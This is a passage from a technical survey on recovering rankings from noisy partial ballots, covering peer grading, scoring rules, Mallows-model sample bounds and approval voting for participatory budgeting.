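This is the order in the published rule. The differences after the first row are less than one percent of the class, so ignoring them reduces accuracy only slightly. An organiser might well prefer to ignore them, because it would be hard to explain to a student that their paper would have ranked higher if a grader had put it last.

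The exact order also depends on details of the matrix that are difficult to measure. To test this, Caragiannis and colleagues drew samples of 100 and 1,000 graders from the artificial populations, estimated a matrix from each sample, and computed the best rule for it. They then calculated how accurate that rule would be for the whole population:

| Population | Borda | Rule from 100 graders | Rule from 1,000 graders | Rule from the full matrix |
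|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows | 84.38% | 84.95% | 85.14% | 85.15% |
| Random utility | 76.79% | 77.51% | 77.85% | 77.89% |

A sample of 100 graders was enough to achieve about three quarters of the possible gain in the Mallows population and two thirds in the random utility population. The order of the types was less stable. Only one of the 100 sampled Mallows graders put the best paper last, so a last place looked like strong evidence against a paper, and type (1,1,1,1,1,6) fell from second to sixth. Type (1,1,1,1,1,5) stayed ahead of (1,1,1,1,1,2) in both Mallows samples, but not in the sample of 100 random utility graders.

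These tests assume that the sample comes from the same population as the class. The Patras matrices for 2015 and 2016 differ considerably, so a more demanding test would apply one year's rule to the other year's students.

### Changing the points for each position

A less radical option is to keep adding up points but change how many each position earns. Caragiannis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation*, assumed that the organiser already knows part of the ground truth, given as a list of pairs in their correct order, each weighted by importance. They looked for points s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_k ≥ 0 that maximise the total weight of the pairs that the resulting ranking orders correctly.

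Any fixed set of points can perform badly on arbitrary ballots. Suppose a rule awards 3, 2 and 1 points, and the organiser knows that a is better than b. If a comes second four times and b comes first three times, b wins by nine points to eight. Awarding one point for either of the top two positions would put a ahead by four to three. Repeating this pattern with other pairs gives ballots on which the first rule gets every known pair wrong and the second gets every one right. The example requires a to appear on more ballots than b, which cannot happen in a balanced assignment.

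A simple method tries the k rules that give one point to each of the top t positions and none to the rest, for t from 1 to k, and keeps the best. Any decreasing set of points is a weighted sum of these rules, so if a beats b under the optimal points, a must also beat b under at least one of the rules. Together, the k rules therefore get right every known pair that the optimal points do, and the best rule gets at least 1/k of the total weight of those pairs. No better guarantee is possible for this method. An exact algorithm divides the space of possible points into regions that satisfy different sets of pairs. Its running time is polynomial for fixed k, but it was too slow for the experiments even at k = 6. When k can grow, guaranteeing more than 23/24 of the optimum is NP-hard.

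To test the idea on people, the researchers asked 392 visitors to a technology exhibition in Patras in 2016 to rank six of 48 countries by population and six of 36 cities by cost of living. The optimal points come from a search over a grid of possible values.

| Rule | Countries | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the k simple rules | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Borda | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| Harmonic (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) | 80.9% | 82.5% |
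| Optimal points | 81.8% | 84.0% |

The optimal points correctly order 21 more of the 1,128 pairs of countries than Borda does, and 12 more of the 630 pairs of cities. These small gains are probably overestimates, because the search for the points used the same ballots and complete ground truth as the evaluation. In simulations, the optimal points differed greatly from run to run while their accuracy barely changed, which suggests that they partly fit chance features of the ballots. The harmonic rule's lead over Borda is just as uncertain. It is 11 pairs of countries and three pairs of cities, and Borda was always ahead in the simulations.

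The scores were also not adjusted for how often a candidate appeared. Some cities were in 57 bundles and others in 70. For a city of average cost, 13 extra bundles would add about 32 Borda points, enough to move it by at least three places out of 36. Ranking cities by their average points per bundle might well have helped more than optimising the points.

In a large class with a balanced assignment, changing the points for each rank can gain even less. Any positional rule then depends only on a paper's type, so it cannot beat the best type-ordering rule. For the Patras students, this limits the gain over Borda to 0.4 points in 2015 and 0.7 in 2016.

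All these noise models also assume that graders make mistakes independently, and the country experiment suggests that this assumption can fail. Each country was in about 49 rankings, so independent mistakes should largely have cancelled out. In simulations with the same bundles and independent mistakes, Borda ordered 92% to 93% of the country pairs correctly, compared with 80% with real people. A likely reason is that many visitors had the same wrong ideas about which countries are large. Students may share misconceptions too, for example by overrating the same faulty proof. Adding graders or choosing better points can't correct a mistake that most graders make.

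### Giving good graders more weight

In their 2014 paper, Caragiannis and colleagues tested several rules meant to give more weight to the rankings of better graders. The rules were based on variants of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. A student's weight depended on how well the student's own paper did, which in turn depended on the weights of its graders. The researchers found no significant improvement and attributed this to the small size of the bundles.

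Small bundles make it hard to identify the good graders. With 1,000 papers and k = 8, a random assignment repeats about 600 comparisons, so on average another grader also judges only about one of the 28 pairs each student compares. The organisers can hardly check graders against each other directly, so they have to rely on the students' own papers, whose positions are also uncertain.

In the simulated population, however, weighting the graders could have improved accuracy. With k = 6, the better half of the Mallows graders reverse about 0.9 of the 15 pairs in a bundle, and the worse half about 4.4. If the organisers knew every student's q and weighted the graders accordingly, a rough calculation with the same normal approximation gives an accuracy of about 88%, compared with 84% for unweighted Borda. The failed attempts used random walks, so they do not rule out a useful weighted version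 of Borda. MC4, the strongest random-walk method in the published comparison, was already four points behind Borda at the highest noise level with k = 8, so weighting could have improved such a rule without bringing it level with Borda.

Real students are a harder case, because their exam marks reveal little about how well they grade. Counting the reversed pairs in the published Patras rankings gives these averages, out of 15 pairs:

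| Midterm mark | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more out of 10 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Below 5 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

In 2016, the 20 students with marks of 9 or more reversed 3.2 pairs on average, more than the rest of the class. Giving extra weight to their rankings would probably have made the result slightly worse.

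## Recovering the exact order from ranked subsets

With 1,000 papers, bundles of eight and error-free graders, Borda orders about 94% of the pairs correctly, which leaves about 29,000 pairs in the wrong order. Exact recovery requires every pair to be in the correct order, including the 999 pairs of neighbours in the ground truth, which are the hardest to order.

### Complete rankings

Suppose first that every voter ranks all m candidates with Mallows noise. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah call a rule *pairwise-majority consistent* if it returns the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, whenever such a ranking exists. Kemeny's and Copeland's rules both have this property. Given on the order of log(m/ε) votes, any such rule recovers the true ranking with probability 1−ε.

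The proof starts with one pair, where a is better than b. Swapping the two in any ranking that places a above b gives a ranking at least one pair further from the ground truth, which is therefore at most φ times as probable. Matching each ranking with its swapped version shows that a vote orders the pair correctly with probability at least q = 1/(1+φ). On average, a's lead over b per vote is therefore at least δ = 2q−1 = (1−φ)/(1+φ).

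Count each of W votes as +1 if it favours a and −1 if it favours b. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean, puts the probability that a fails to win the majority at no more than exp(−Wδ²/2). The probability that any of the m(m−1)/2 majorities fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the *union bound*). It is no more than ε if

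W ≥ (2/δ²) · ln(m(m−1)/(2ε)).

For 50 candidates, q = 0.75 and a 90% chance of success, the right-hand side is 75.3, so 76 complete rankings are enough. For 1,000 candidates, 124 are enough. (The published proof has 2Wδ² in the exponent, which would be correct for votes counted as 0 or 1. It would reduce the 76 rankings to 21, which is too few, but the order of growth is the same.)

No rule can avoid the logarithm. Consider the m−1 rankings that differ from the ground truth by one swap of neighbours. Any set of n votes is at least φⁿ times as probable under the ground truth as under one of these rankings. A rule that recovers each of them with probability 1−ε when it is true must therefore return it by mistake with probability at least φⁿ(1−ε) when it is not. Only one mistake can happen at a time, so these probabilities add up to at most ε, which gives

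n ≥ ln((m−1)(1−ε)/ε) / ln(1/φ).

In the example, this lower bound is only six rankings. A sharper argument, which is not in the paper, almost closes the gap. The 50 candidates form 25 pairs of neighbours in the true ranking: first and second, third and fourth, and so on. Each vote orders each of these pairs correctly with probability exactly q, independently of the other pairs and of which places the pairs occupy. Even a rule given the rest of the ground truth would have to order each of the 25 pairs. With 24 votes, its chance of getting all of them right is at most 89%, so at least 25 votes are necessary.

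Exact binomial probabilities show that 29 votes are enough. The majority then fails on a given pair of neighbours with probability 0.18%, or 8.7% over all 49 such pairs, and pairs further apart add almost nothing to this. So Hoeffding's inequality overstates the number of rankings needed by a factor of about 2.6.

The choice of rule matters much more. Under plurality, a voter puts the candidate in true position i first with probability proportional to φ^(i−1), so the weakest candidates almost never receive a vote. With 50 candidates and φ = 1/3, plurality needs at least 10²² votes for a success rate of 75%. A plurality vote is an approval ballot with t = 1. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* shows that if the number of approvals varies at random, a number of votes polynomial in m is enough.

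Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah prove an upper bound of order m²·log(m/ε) for Borda. This is probably far too high for complete rankings, because the proof allows for a candidate moving m places in a single vote, and under Mallows noise with a fixed φ a candidate rarely moves more than a few.

### Ballots that rank a subset

Fotakis and colleagues extended the logarithmic result to the selective Mallows model, in which the noise acts only on the candidates in the voter's bundle. Their result depends on the *pair frequency* f, which is the share of ballots that include both members of the pair that appears together least often. Complete rankings have f = 1. If every ballot compares one pair and all pairs appear equally often, f is about 2/m².

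For each candidate, their estimator counts how many others beat it on a majority of the ballots that contain both. A tie counts as a defeat for both candidates. The estimator then sorts the candidates from fewest defeats to most, ordering those with equal counts at random. If every majority agrees with the true order, the candidate in true position j has exactly j−1 defeats, so the estimator recovers the order exactly.

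A voter orders any two candidates in a bundle correctly with probability at least q, so the Hoeffding argument still applies. Every pair meets at least fn times, and it is enough to have

n ≥ 2·ln(m(m−1)/(2ε)) / (f·δ²),

which is of order log(m/ε)/(f(1−φ)²). In simulations by Fotakis and colleagues with 20 candidates and φ = 0.135, the number of ballots needed for 95% success did grow in proportion to 1/f.

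With 50 candidates and ballots that rank six of them, f is (6·5)/(50·49), or about 1/82. Getting the 75.3 comparisons per pair then takes about 6,150 ballots. The next table gives the numbers for other ballot lengths, again for q = 0.75 and 90% success, assuming every pair appears together equally often.

| Candidates ranked per ballot | Ballots | Candidates read in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92,250 | 184,500 |
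| 6 | 6,150 | 36,900 |
| 10 | 2,050 | 20,500 |
| 25 | 308 | 7,700 |
| 50 | 76 | 3,800 |

The bound on the number of pairwise decisions is about 92,000 in every row. Longer ballots reduce the total reading because a voter who reads k candidates makes k(k−1)/2 decisions. This reduction depends on voters judging long lists as carefully as short ones, which is doubtful for 50 exam papers.

If the organisers draw each subset at random, some pairs meet less often than the average. Fotakis and colleagues expected similar results in this case and tested it by simulation. For the upper bound, a proof takes one more step. If two candidates share a ballot with probability f, averaging the Hoeffding bound over the number of meetings gives a failure probability per pair of at most

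(1 − f(1 − exp(−δ²/2)))ⁿ.

In the example, the requirement rises by about 6%, to 6,540 ballots. It never rises by more than about 27%, whatever the noise.

As with complete rankings, these figures are too high. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a direct estimate of the failure probabilities gives roughly 3,200 random ballots of six candidates each. If each voter instead formed a complete Mallows ranking and reported six candidates from it, the figure would be about 2,700. The two figures are similar because both models treat neighbouring candidates alike.

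### How tight the bounds are

Fotakis and colleagues prove their lower bound by applying the same swapping argument to ballots of different lengths. In their construction, a share f of the voters rank every candidate and the rest rank much smaller subsets, so the total number of meetings is at most fm²n. A *perfect matching* divides the candidates into m/2 pairs, and one can choose m/2 such matchings with no pair in common. At least one of these matchings therefore has at most 2fmn meetings, and at least m/4 of its pairs meet no more than 8fn times each.

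Now choose a ground truth in which the members of each pair are neighbours. Swapping any one of these rarely compared pairs gives another plausible ground truth, and the ballots are at least φ^(8fn) times as probable under the first as under the second. Adding up the possible mistakes as before gives

n ≥ ln(m(1−ε)/(4ε)) / (8f·ln(1/φ)).

Fotakis and colleagues describe their upper and lower bounds as essentially tight. The bounds depend on m, ε and f in the same way, but they leave the constants open and depend differently on the noise parameter φ. At φ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1−φ)² in the upper bound is 100, while 1/ln(1/φ) in the lower bound is 9.5. For noise this high, the upper bound has the right form, because deciding which of two neighbours is better is like deciding which way a coin is biased. For a coin with bias δ, that takes on the order of 1/δ² tosses.

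The sharper argument with 25 separate contests also works for subsets. If every pair of the 50 candidates appears together on the same number of ballots, every rule needs at least 25 comparisons per pair, or about 2,040 ballots ranking six candidates each.

### Why one round of peer grading is not enough

In the exam with 1,000 papers and k = 8, a given pair of papers appears together in a student's ranking 56/999, or 0.056, times on average. At q = 0.75, the Hoeffding bound for 90% success is about 123 joint appearances. Reaching it would take about 2,200 rounds of grading, or a single round in which every student ranks about 352 papers.

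Even perfect graders would not solve the problem, because they cannot determine the order of neighbours that never share a bundle. If one divides the ground truth into 500 pairs of neighbours, on average only 28 pairs have both members in the same bundle, and the order within the other 472 remains unknown. The ballots therefore fit about 2⁴⁷² different orders equally well, and no rule can do better than guess among them. The same is true of imperfect graders under the selective model.

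### Approximate positions and the top of the ranking

With too few ballots for the exact order, one can still ask how far the estimator moves each candidate. Fotakis and colleagues proved that, with probability 1−ε, no candidate ends up further from its true position than a distance of order

(1/(f·ln(1/φ))) · (1 + ln(m/ε)/(fn)).

The proof separates a candidate's close rivals from its distant ones. A rival is close if it is within L places of the candidate, counting only the candidates in the bundle, on at least a share 1/λ of all ballots. At most 2L rivals can be that near on any one ballot, so a candidate has at most 2Lλ close rivals. The estimator may put these on the wrong side of the candidate. Distant rivals are usually more than L places away when they appear on the same ballot as the candidate, and voters then reverse the pair with a probability that shrinks exponentially in L. With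 suitable choices of L and λ, the majority orders the candidate correctly against every distant rival.

The result is vacuous for small bundles. If every ballot has k candidates, 1/f is smaller than m only when k(k−1) is larger than m−1. With six of 50 candidates on each ballot, 1/f is about 82, which is more than the length of the whole ranking. Candidates on a ballot this short are never more than five places apart, so there is little distinction between close and distant rivals.

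When pairs meet often enough, the same idea reduces the cost of finding the top s candidates in their correct order. For s well above 1/(f·ln(1/φ)), the number of ballots is of order

log(s/ε)/(f(1−φ)²) + log(m/ε)/(f²·s·ln(1/φ)).

The first term reflects the votes needed to order the leading candidates among their close rivals, and the second reflects the votes needed to identify them. If voters could rank a million candidates completely, finding the top 100 would take roughly a third as many votes as recovering the whole order.

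Fotakis and colleagues also show how to search for the most likely ranking, the one that agrees with the most pairwise decisions inside the bundles. Their algorithm starts from the majority-based order and considers only rankings that keep every candidate within R places of its starting position. Only candidates that start near a given point in the order could end up either above or below it, so the algorithm can build the ranking from the top down and track just those candidates. Its running time is of order m·R²·2^(6R), which grows only linearly with m, but at R = 5 the factor multiplying m is already about 27 billion. The search is useful when ballots are scarce, because with enough ballots the majorities form a single ranking, which is then also the most likely one.

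### When close candidates are harder to tell apart

In the Mallows model, voters order neighbours correctly with probability q no matter how many candidates there are. This assumption is generous because, if exam papers have a numerical quality within a fixed range, neighbouring papers in a larger class are closer in quality and harder to distinguish.

The Plackett-Luce model has this property. In this model, a voter ranks a candidate with score x above one with score y with probability eˣ/(eˣ+eʸ). Hajek and colleagues assume that all scores lie between −b and b and measure the squared error of the estimated scores. For the average error to vanish as m grows, the total number of readings nk must be at least of order m. With random bundles, order m·log m is enough. Maximum likelihood works with that many readings, and so does a simpler method that breaks each ranking into pairs and treats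 the pairs as independent.

The exam has 8,000 readings, slightly more than m·ln m (6,900), but the error can still be large because of the constants in the bound. With b = 2, the best paper beats the worst 98% of the time. For some sets of scores in this range, the lower bound gives a typical error of at least 0.23 per paper. If 1,000 scores are spaced evenly between −2 and 2, neighbours differ by 0.004, so an error of 0.23 corresponds to about 58 places.

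*Low Rank for Rank* (2026) proves that if every estimated score is within e of the true one, and the top candidates lead the rest by more than 2e, the estimates identify exactly those candidates. For this condition to guarantee the whole order of the evenly spaced papers, e would have to be below 0.002. By the lower bound of Hajek and colleagues, reducing even the typical error to that level takes about 125,000 readings of each paper.

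Larger bundles also make each reading more informative under this model. The lower bound on the squared error of unbiased estimates contains the factor 1/(1 − H/k), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. The factor is 4 for pairs and 1.5 for bundles of eight. In simulations with 1,024 candidates and the same number of readings, replacing complete rankings with pairs increased the squared error four- to sixfold.

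### Counting wins instead of majorities

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, use no noise model. They define a candidate's score as its probability of beating a random opponent, and rank candidates by the number of comparisons won. Each pair has r chances to be compared, and each chance produces a comparison with probability p. Counting wins finds the top s candidates with high probability if the scores of candidates s and s+1 differ by at least 8·√(ln m/(mpr)). If they differ by only (1/7)·√(ln m/(mpr)), every method fails with probability at least 1/7 for some set of winning probabilities.

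This makes counting wins optimal up to a constant, but only if the winning probabilities can take any values that leave such a gap. When every comparison is right with the same probability q, the scores of neighbours differ by only (2q−1)/m. Shah and Wainwright's guarantee for the full ranking then requires on the order of m³·log m/(2q−1)² comparisons in total, while pairwise majorities need only about m²·log m/(2q−1)².

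Counting wins is less efficient here because the totals of two neighbouring candidates also include random variation in their results against everyone else. For 50 candidates at q = 0.75, counting wins needs about 620 comparisons per pair by a normal approximation, while majorities need about 50 by an exact binomial calculation. With bundles, a Borda score is essentially a count of wins, so Borda is a poor choice for exact recovery under selective noise, even though it works well for getting most pairs right.

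Real comparisons may not have a constant q, however, and counting wins tolerates that. In simulations with 500 candidates, it found the top 125 without error even when one candidate's results contradicted any overall order, a case that defeated a competing method built on a model of hidden scores. It also did better than that method on three sets of answers from paid online workers:

| Task | Candidates | Comparisons | Wrong answers | Comparisons per pair |
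|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 16 | 408 | 17% | 3.4 |
| Pitch of piano keys | 10 | 265 | 20% | 5.9 |
| Spelling mistakes | 8 | 184 | 40% | 6.6 |

If all pairs within a task were equally hard, the Hoeffding bound for recovering the exact order with 90% probability would be about 33, 34 and 282 comparisons per pair for the three tasks. Data sets like these are large enough to find the leading candidates fairly well, but far too small to guarantee the whole order.

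### Recent bounds and the assumption of independence

Alimohammadi and Asgari (2025), in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics*, replace Kendall tau distance with one based on how many places each candidate moves. Their estimate of the true ranking is fast to compute, and they bound its failure probability by m!·exp(−n/(3m⁴)) for n complete rankings. With 50 candidates, it takes about 2.8 billion rankings to bring the bound down to 10%. The bound also cannot hold at every noise level, because it contains no noise parameter and no fixed number of votes can reveal the order as votes approach pure chance.

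If the exact order can't be recovered, organisers can report a range of possible ranks for each candidate. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) does this for several models, including one in which voters choose a favourite from a subset under Plackett-Luce noise. The paper's design for that case uses every possible subset of a given size equally often. For subsets of six from 50 candidates, that requires at least 15.9 million ballots.

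Another approach is to discard inconsistent judgements. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, rank language models by having a judge model compare their answers to the same prompt. They reword each prompt several times and drop the versions whose comparisons contain too many cycles. Condorcet's restarts are the strictest form of this filter. For 50 candidates at q = 0.75, the restarts would reduce the number of complete sets of comparisons that majority voting needs from about 50 to 29, but almost no set would pass. The reduction comes entirely from better accuracy on distant pairs, since accuracy on neighbours stays at q.

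All the logarithmic bounds assume that voters make mistakes independently. In *Social Learning of Ranking*, Haddadan and Gao (2026) study voters who see earlier answers about the same pair and combine them with their own impression. Once one answer leads by two votes, every later voter rationally follows it, so the leading answer is right with probability 1/(1+φ²) however many people vote. At q = 0.75 this probability is 90%, and a two-vote lead appears after 3.2 votes on average. With 50 candidates, the chance that all 49 pairs of neighbours come out right is about 0.6%. Haddadan and Gao can still recover a short list of leading candidates, and adding a few voters who report only their own impression shortens the list.

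When some votes are dishonest, global information about the order becomes important. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) proves this for electorates in which a share η of the votes may be corrupt. If each voter reveals the order of only a fixed number of candidates, the error in estimating the distribution of votes can grow like η√m, whereas with complete rankings it need not grow with m. The proof uses a φ close to 1, where different true rankings produce almost the same ballots on any few candidates. Pairwise majorities are more robust at q = 0.75, where, with enough votes, they still favour the better candidate as long as fewer than a third of the ballots on each pair are dishonest.

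## Why approval ballots of one fixed size fail

With 50 candidates and q = 0.75, 29 complete rankings are enough to recover the true order with 90% probability, while ballots that name only a favourite require at least 10²² votes. Letting each voter approve more candidates does not fix this if every voter approves the same number t. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* proves that the votes needed for exact recovery still grow exponentially with m, whatever t is.

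### From a private ranking to a set

Each voter here approves the top t candidates of a private Mallows ranking. An equivalent process compares candidates in pairs without building a ranking, and starts again only if no set of t candidates beats everyone outside it. It restarts less often than a process that requires the comparisons to form a full ranking. With eight candidates, t = 4 and q = 0.75, about one round in 57 succeeds, compared with one in 220 for the full ranking.

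Both procedures return a set S with probability proportional to φ^δ, where δ is the number of pairs in which an approved candidate is truly worse than an unapproved one. Procaccia and Shah, in *Is Approval Voting Optimal Given Approval Votes?*, give the main step of the proof. Every ranking with S on top reverses the same δ pairs between S and the other candidates. The remaining reversals are within S or within the other candidates, and summing over all orders of these two groups gives a factor that depends only on t, m and φ.

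δ also equals the sum of the approved candidates' true positions minus t(t+1)/2. With four candidates, t = 2 and φ = 1/3, voters approve the pair {1,2} 62% of the time, {1,3} 21%, {1,4} and {2,3} 7% each, {2,4} 2% and {3,4} 1%.

Replacing an approved candidate with an unapproved neighbour one place lower adds one to δ. So when a ballot approves exactly one of two neighbours, it approves the better one with probability q = 1/(1+φ). Such a ballot gives as much information about their order as a direct comparison would. But for some pairs of neighbours, these ballots almost never occur.

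### The lower bound

The proof looks at the two worst candidates when t is small and at the two best when t is large.

Repeated insertion gives a short route to the first part. The worst candidate enters the list last and takes position j with probability φ^(m−j)/S_m, where S_m = 1+φ+…+φ^(m−1). Adding up over the top t positions gives φ^(m−t)·S_t/S_m, which is at most φ^(m−t). The second-worst candidate enters one step earlier, so its chance of reaching the top t is at most φ^(m−1−t), and the last insertion cannot move it up. A ballot therefore includes at least one of the two with probability at most

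φ^(m−t) + φ^(m−1−t) ≤ 2φ^(m−1−t).

Reversing all the rankings turns the worst candidates into the best and the top t positions into the bottom t. By the same argument, a ballot leaves out at least one of the two best candidates with probability at most 2φ^(t−1).

Now suppose there are fewer than ¼·φ^(1−m/2) votes. If t ≤ m/2, the probability that any ballot names either of the two worst candidates is less than

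¼·φ^(1−m/2) · 2φ^(m−1−t) = ½·φ^(m/2−t) ≤ ½.

If no ballot names them, both have zero approvals and only a coin toss can order them. The chance of getting them right is therefore below ½ + ½·½ = 75%. If t > m/2, the same calculation with 2φ^(t−1) applies to the two best candidates, who probably appear on every ballot and tie at the top. For a success rate of 75% or more, every fixed t therefore needs at least

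¼·φ^(1−m/2) votes.

No other way of combining the ballots would help. If a ballot treats the two worst candidates alike, swapping them in the true ranking does not change the ballot's probability, so the ballot contains no information about their order. Sorting candidates by approvals already gives the most likely ranking. The likelihood of a proposed true ranking depends on φ raised to the sum, over all candidates, of approvals times position in that ranking. This sum is smallest, and the likelihood highest, when candidates are in descending order of approvals. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* concludes that no rule needs fewer of these votes than sorting by approvals does.

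Caragiannis and colleagues had proved a bound of order φ^(−m) for ballots that approve one candidate. They noted that ballots that veto one candidate (t = m−1) easily separate the worst two candidates but have trouble separating those in the middle of the order. Approving half the candidates is the best compromise, because every pair of neighbours is then within about m/2 places of the approval boundary. This halves the exponent, but the growth is still exponential in m.

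### Why accurate voters make matters worse

With 50 candidates, the bound is about 4,200 votes at q = 0.6, 7×10¹⁰ at q = 0.75 and 10³⁰ at q = 0.95. It is this high because only voters' mistakes provide information about the order within the top t candidates and among the rest. Without mistakes, every voter would approve the same t candidates, and even a million ballots would only identify that group. With mistakes, a weak candidate that is occasionally approved can be ranked above one that is approved even less often.

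*Lengths of Monotone Subsequences in a Mallows Permutation (2013)* shows that such mistakes become rare very quickly, because the probability that a candidate moves a given distance in a Mallows ranking falls geometrically with the distance. When every voter approves 25 of 50 candidates, the approval rates are as follows:

| True position | q = 0.6 | q = 0.75 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 56% | 70% | 95% |
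| 26 | 44% | 30% | 5% |
| 30 | 12% | 0.4% | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 35 | 1.7% | 1 in 59,000 | 1 in 6×10¹² |
| 50 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 850 billion | 1 in 9×10³¹ |

But less accurate voters are not always better. As q approaches one half, the ballots become random sets, and finding any pattern in them takes a huge number of votes. The lower bound does not reflect this, since it falls to a quarter of a vote as φ approaches 1. It covers only the votes needed for a useful ballot to appear and leaves out how many useful ballots are needed to outweigh the wrong ones.

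A normal approximation, which is not in the paper, fills this gap, except at q = 0.95, where a Poisson count replaces it because so few ballots separate the end pairs. The table shows the estimated number of votes needed to recover the whole order of 50 candidates with 90% probability, next to the published bound.

| q | Pairs a voter reverses | Lower bound, any fixed t | Estimate for t = 25 | Complete rankings |
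|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 23% | 5 | 14,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.6 | 7.4% | 4,200 | 850,000 | 200 |
| 0.75 | 2.0% | 7×10¹⁰ | 2×10¹² | 29 |
| 0.95 | 0.2% | 10³⁰ | 10³¹ | 5 |

For t = 25, a q of about 0.53 is close to the best possible. As voters become more accurate beyond that point, recovering the true ranking takes fewer complete rankings but more fixed-size approval ballots.

### Picking the winners is easier

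All these figures are for recovering the whole ranking. The bound comes from pairs at the far ends of the ranking, and someone choosing a few projects to fund doesn't need to order the two worst. With one name per ballot and q = 0.75, seven votes are enough to identify the best of 50 candidates about 90% of the time.

Garg, Gelauff and colleagues (2019), in *Who is in Your Top Three?*, worked out which ballot size finds the winners fastest. If a share a of the ballots approve only the better of two candidates and a share b only the worse, the probability of getting the two in the wrong order after n votes falls roughly like

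(1 − (√a − √b)²)ⁿ.

The speed at which an election recovers the correct outcome depends on the relevant pair that takes longest to order. When selecting W winners under Mallows noise, that pair is always the last winner and the first loser, in positions W and W+1 of the ground truth. Since they are neighbours, b = φa, and the best ballot size t is the one that separates them most often. A mixture of sizes separates them at the average of the rates for those sizes, which cannot exceed the rate for the best single size. Varying the ballot size therefore cannot speed up the choice of winners under this model, although it does help recover the full order.

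For a single winner, the probabilities of the sets give a formula that Garg and colleagues do not state. The share of ballots that separate the best two candidates is proportional to

φ^t · (1 − φ^t) · (1 − φ^(m−t)).

When m is large, this is greatest near φ^t = ½, or t = ln 2/ln(1/φ). With 50 candidates, approving one name is best up to φ of about 0.6, three at φ = 0.8, seven at 0.9 and 12 at 0.95. This agrees with the paper's numerical results, in which one name is best at low noise, but at φ = 0.999 voters should approve 25 of 50 candidates even to find a single winner. With more winners to find, t = W is best at low noise, and the best t again moves towards half the candidates as noise rises.

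They then used real rankings from five participatory budgeting elections, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, and from 28 other elections and surveys. They worked out from each ranking which candidates the voter would have approved for different values of t. In a 2016 Boston election, 400 one-name ballots picked the eventual winner 80% of the time, while 400 ballots with two or three names did so 99.9% of the time. The winner was often in a voter's top three but not first, and the runner-up was often outside the top three.

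Across the data, the best ballot sizes were similar to the best sizes under Mallows noise with φ between 0.8 and 0.9. To choose about four winners from more than ten candidates, Garg and colleagues recommend about six approvals. The budgeting elections they helped run typically allowed four or five, although cities often funded six to ten of 15 to 20 projects. The recommendation is a rough guide, since the numbers of candidates and winners explained only about 27% of the variation in the best size. In these tests, "winner" means the winner of the full count, which is not necessarily the best project. The simulated ballots also assume that people asked for six names would choose the top six of the ranking they gave.

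### When counting approvals finds the best candidate

Sorting by approvals gives the most likely full ranking, but the first candidate in that ranking is not automatically the most likely to be best. A candidate's probability of being best is the total probability of all rankings that put it first. Procaccia and Shah proved that, under the usual Mallows model, the candidate most likely to be best is also first in the most likely ranking. Swapping a and b in a ranking that has a first and b in position j changes the sum of approvals times positions by j−1 times the difference between their approvals. If a has more approvals, every ranking with a first is therefore more probable than its counterpart with b first.

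The result depends on measuring mistakes by the Kendall tau distance. Suppose five voters approve {b,c}, {b,c}, {a,d}, {a,b} and {a,c}. Candidates a, b and c have three approvals each, and with Kendall tau they are equally likely to be best. If the probability of a vote instead depends on the largest number of places that any candidate moves, or on how many candidates are out of place, b and c are more likely to be best than a. Under these distances it matters which candidates were approved together, and a count of approvals leaves that out. When each voter names only one candidate, there is no such information to leave out, and Procaccia and Shah show that plurality then finds the most likely best candidate under very mild conditions.

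In practice the loss seems small. The researchers took data from paid online workers who had ranked four images by number of dots, or four states of a sliding puzzle by distance from the solution. Each group had about 20 votes, and the researchers kept only the top two candidates from each vote. A maximum likelihood rule that learned the workers' error pattern from 90% of the groups found the best candidate more often than counting approvals did, but by at most 4.5%. With more candidates, learning such a pattern would be much harder because the number of possible ballots grows quickly.

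### Is it reasonable to keep φ fixed?

"Exponential in m" assumes that φ stays the same while the number of candidates grows, which is a strong assumption. Boehmer and colleagues point out that increasing m at a fixed φ amounts to adding candidates at the bottom of the true order, so the share of reversed pairs shrinks. They suggest that this may suit lists of recommended smartphones, where later entries are worse. But if new exam papers or project proposals are of random quality, they fill the gaps between the existing ones and make neighbours harder to tell apart.

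To keep the expected share of reversed pairs constant, φ has to rise towards 1. Boehmer and colleagues prove that m(1−φ) then approaches a constant β. Starr (2009), in *Thermodynamic Limit for the Mallows Model on S_n*, had studied the same scaling, φ = 1−β/m, as the natural limit of the model for large m. Substituting it into the lower bound gives

¼·φ^(1−m/2) → ¼·e^(β/2),

which no longer depends on m. If voters reverse 23% of all pairs, β is about 6.5 and the bound approaches seven votes. At 10%, β is about 18 and the bound approaches 2,200, which is still a serious number but does not grow with the candidates.

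The previously rare ballots also become more common. *The Limit of the Empirical Measure of the Product of Two (2017)* proves that, under this scaling, any candidate lands in a given fraction y of the positions with probability at least y·e^(−β) in the limit. The probability that the worst candidate lands in the top half of the ranking tends to exactly 1/(1+e^(β/2)), which is about 4% at β = 6.5. At that value, about 7% of the ballots approve exactly one of the two worst candidates.

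Exact recovery still takes many votes, because neighbouring candidates are now almost equally good and q approaches one half. Fixed-size ballots and complete rankings both need on the order of m²·log m votes. In the table for 50 candidates, fixed-size ballots need about six times as many voters as complete rankings at q = 0.53, and nearly 10¹¹ times as many at q = 0.75. The students in Patras reversed between 17% and 27% of the pairs in their bundles. If voters disagree that much about a full set of candidates, the exponential bound is not the main obstacle.

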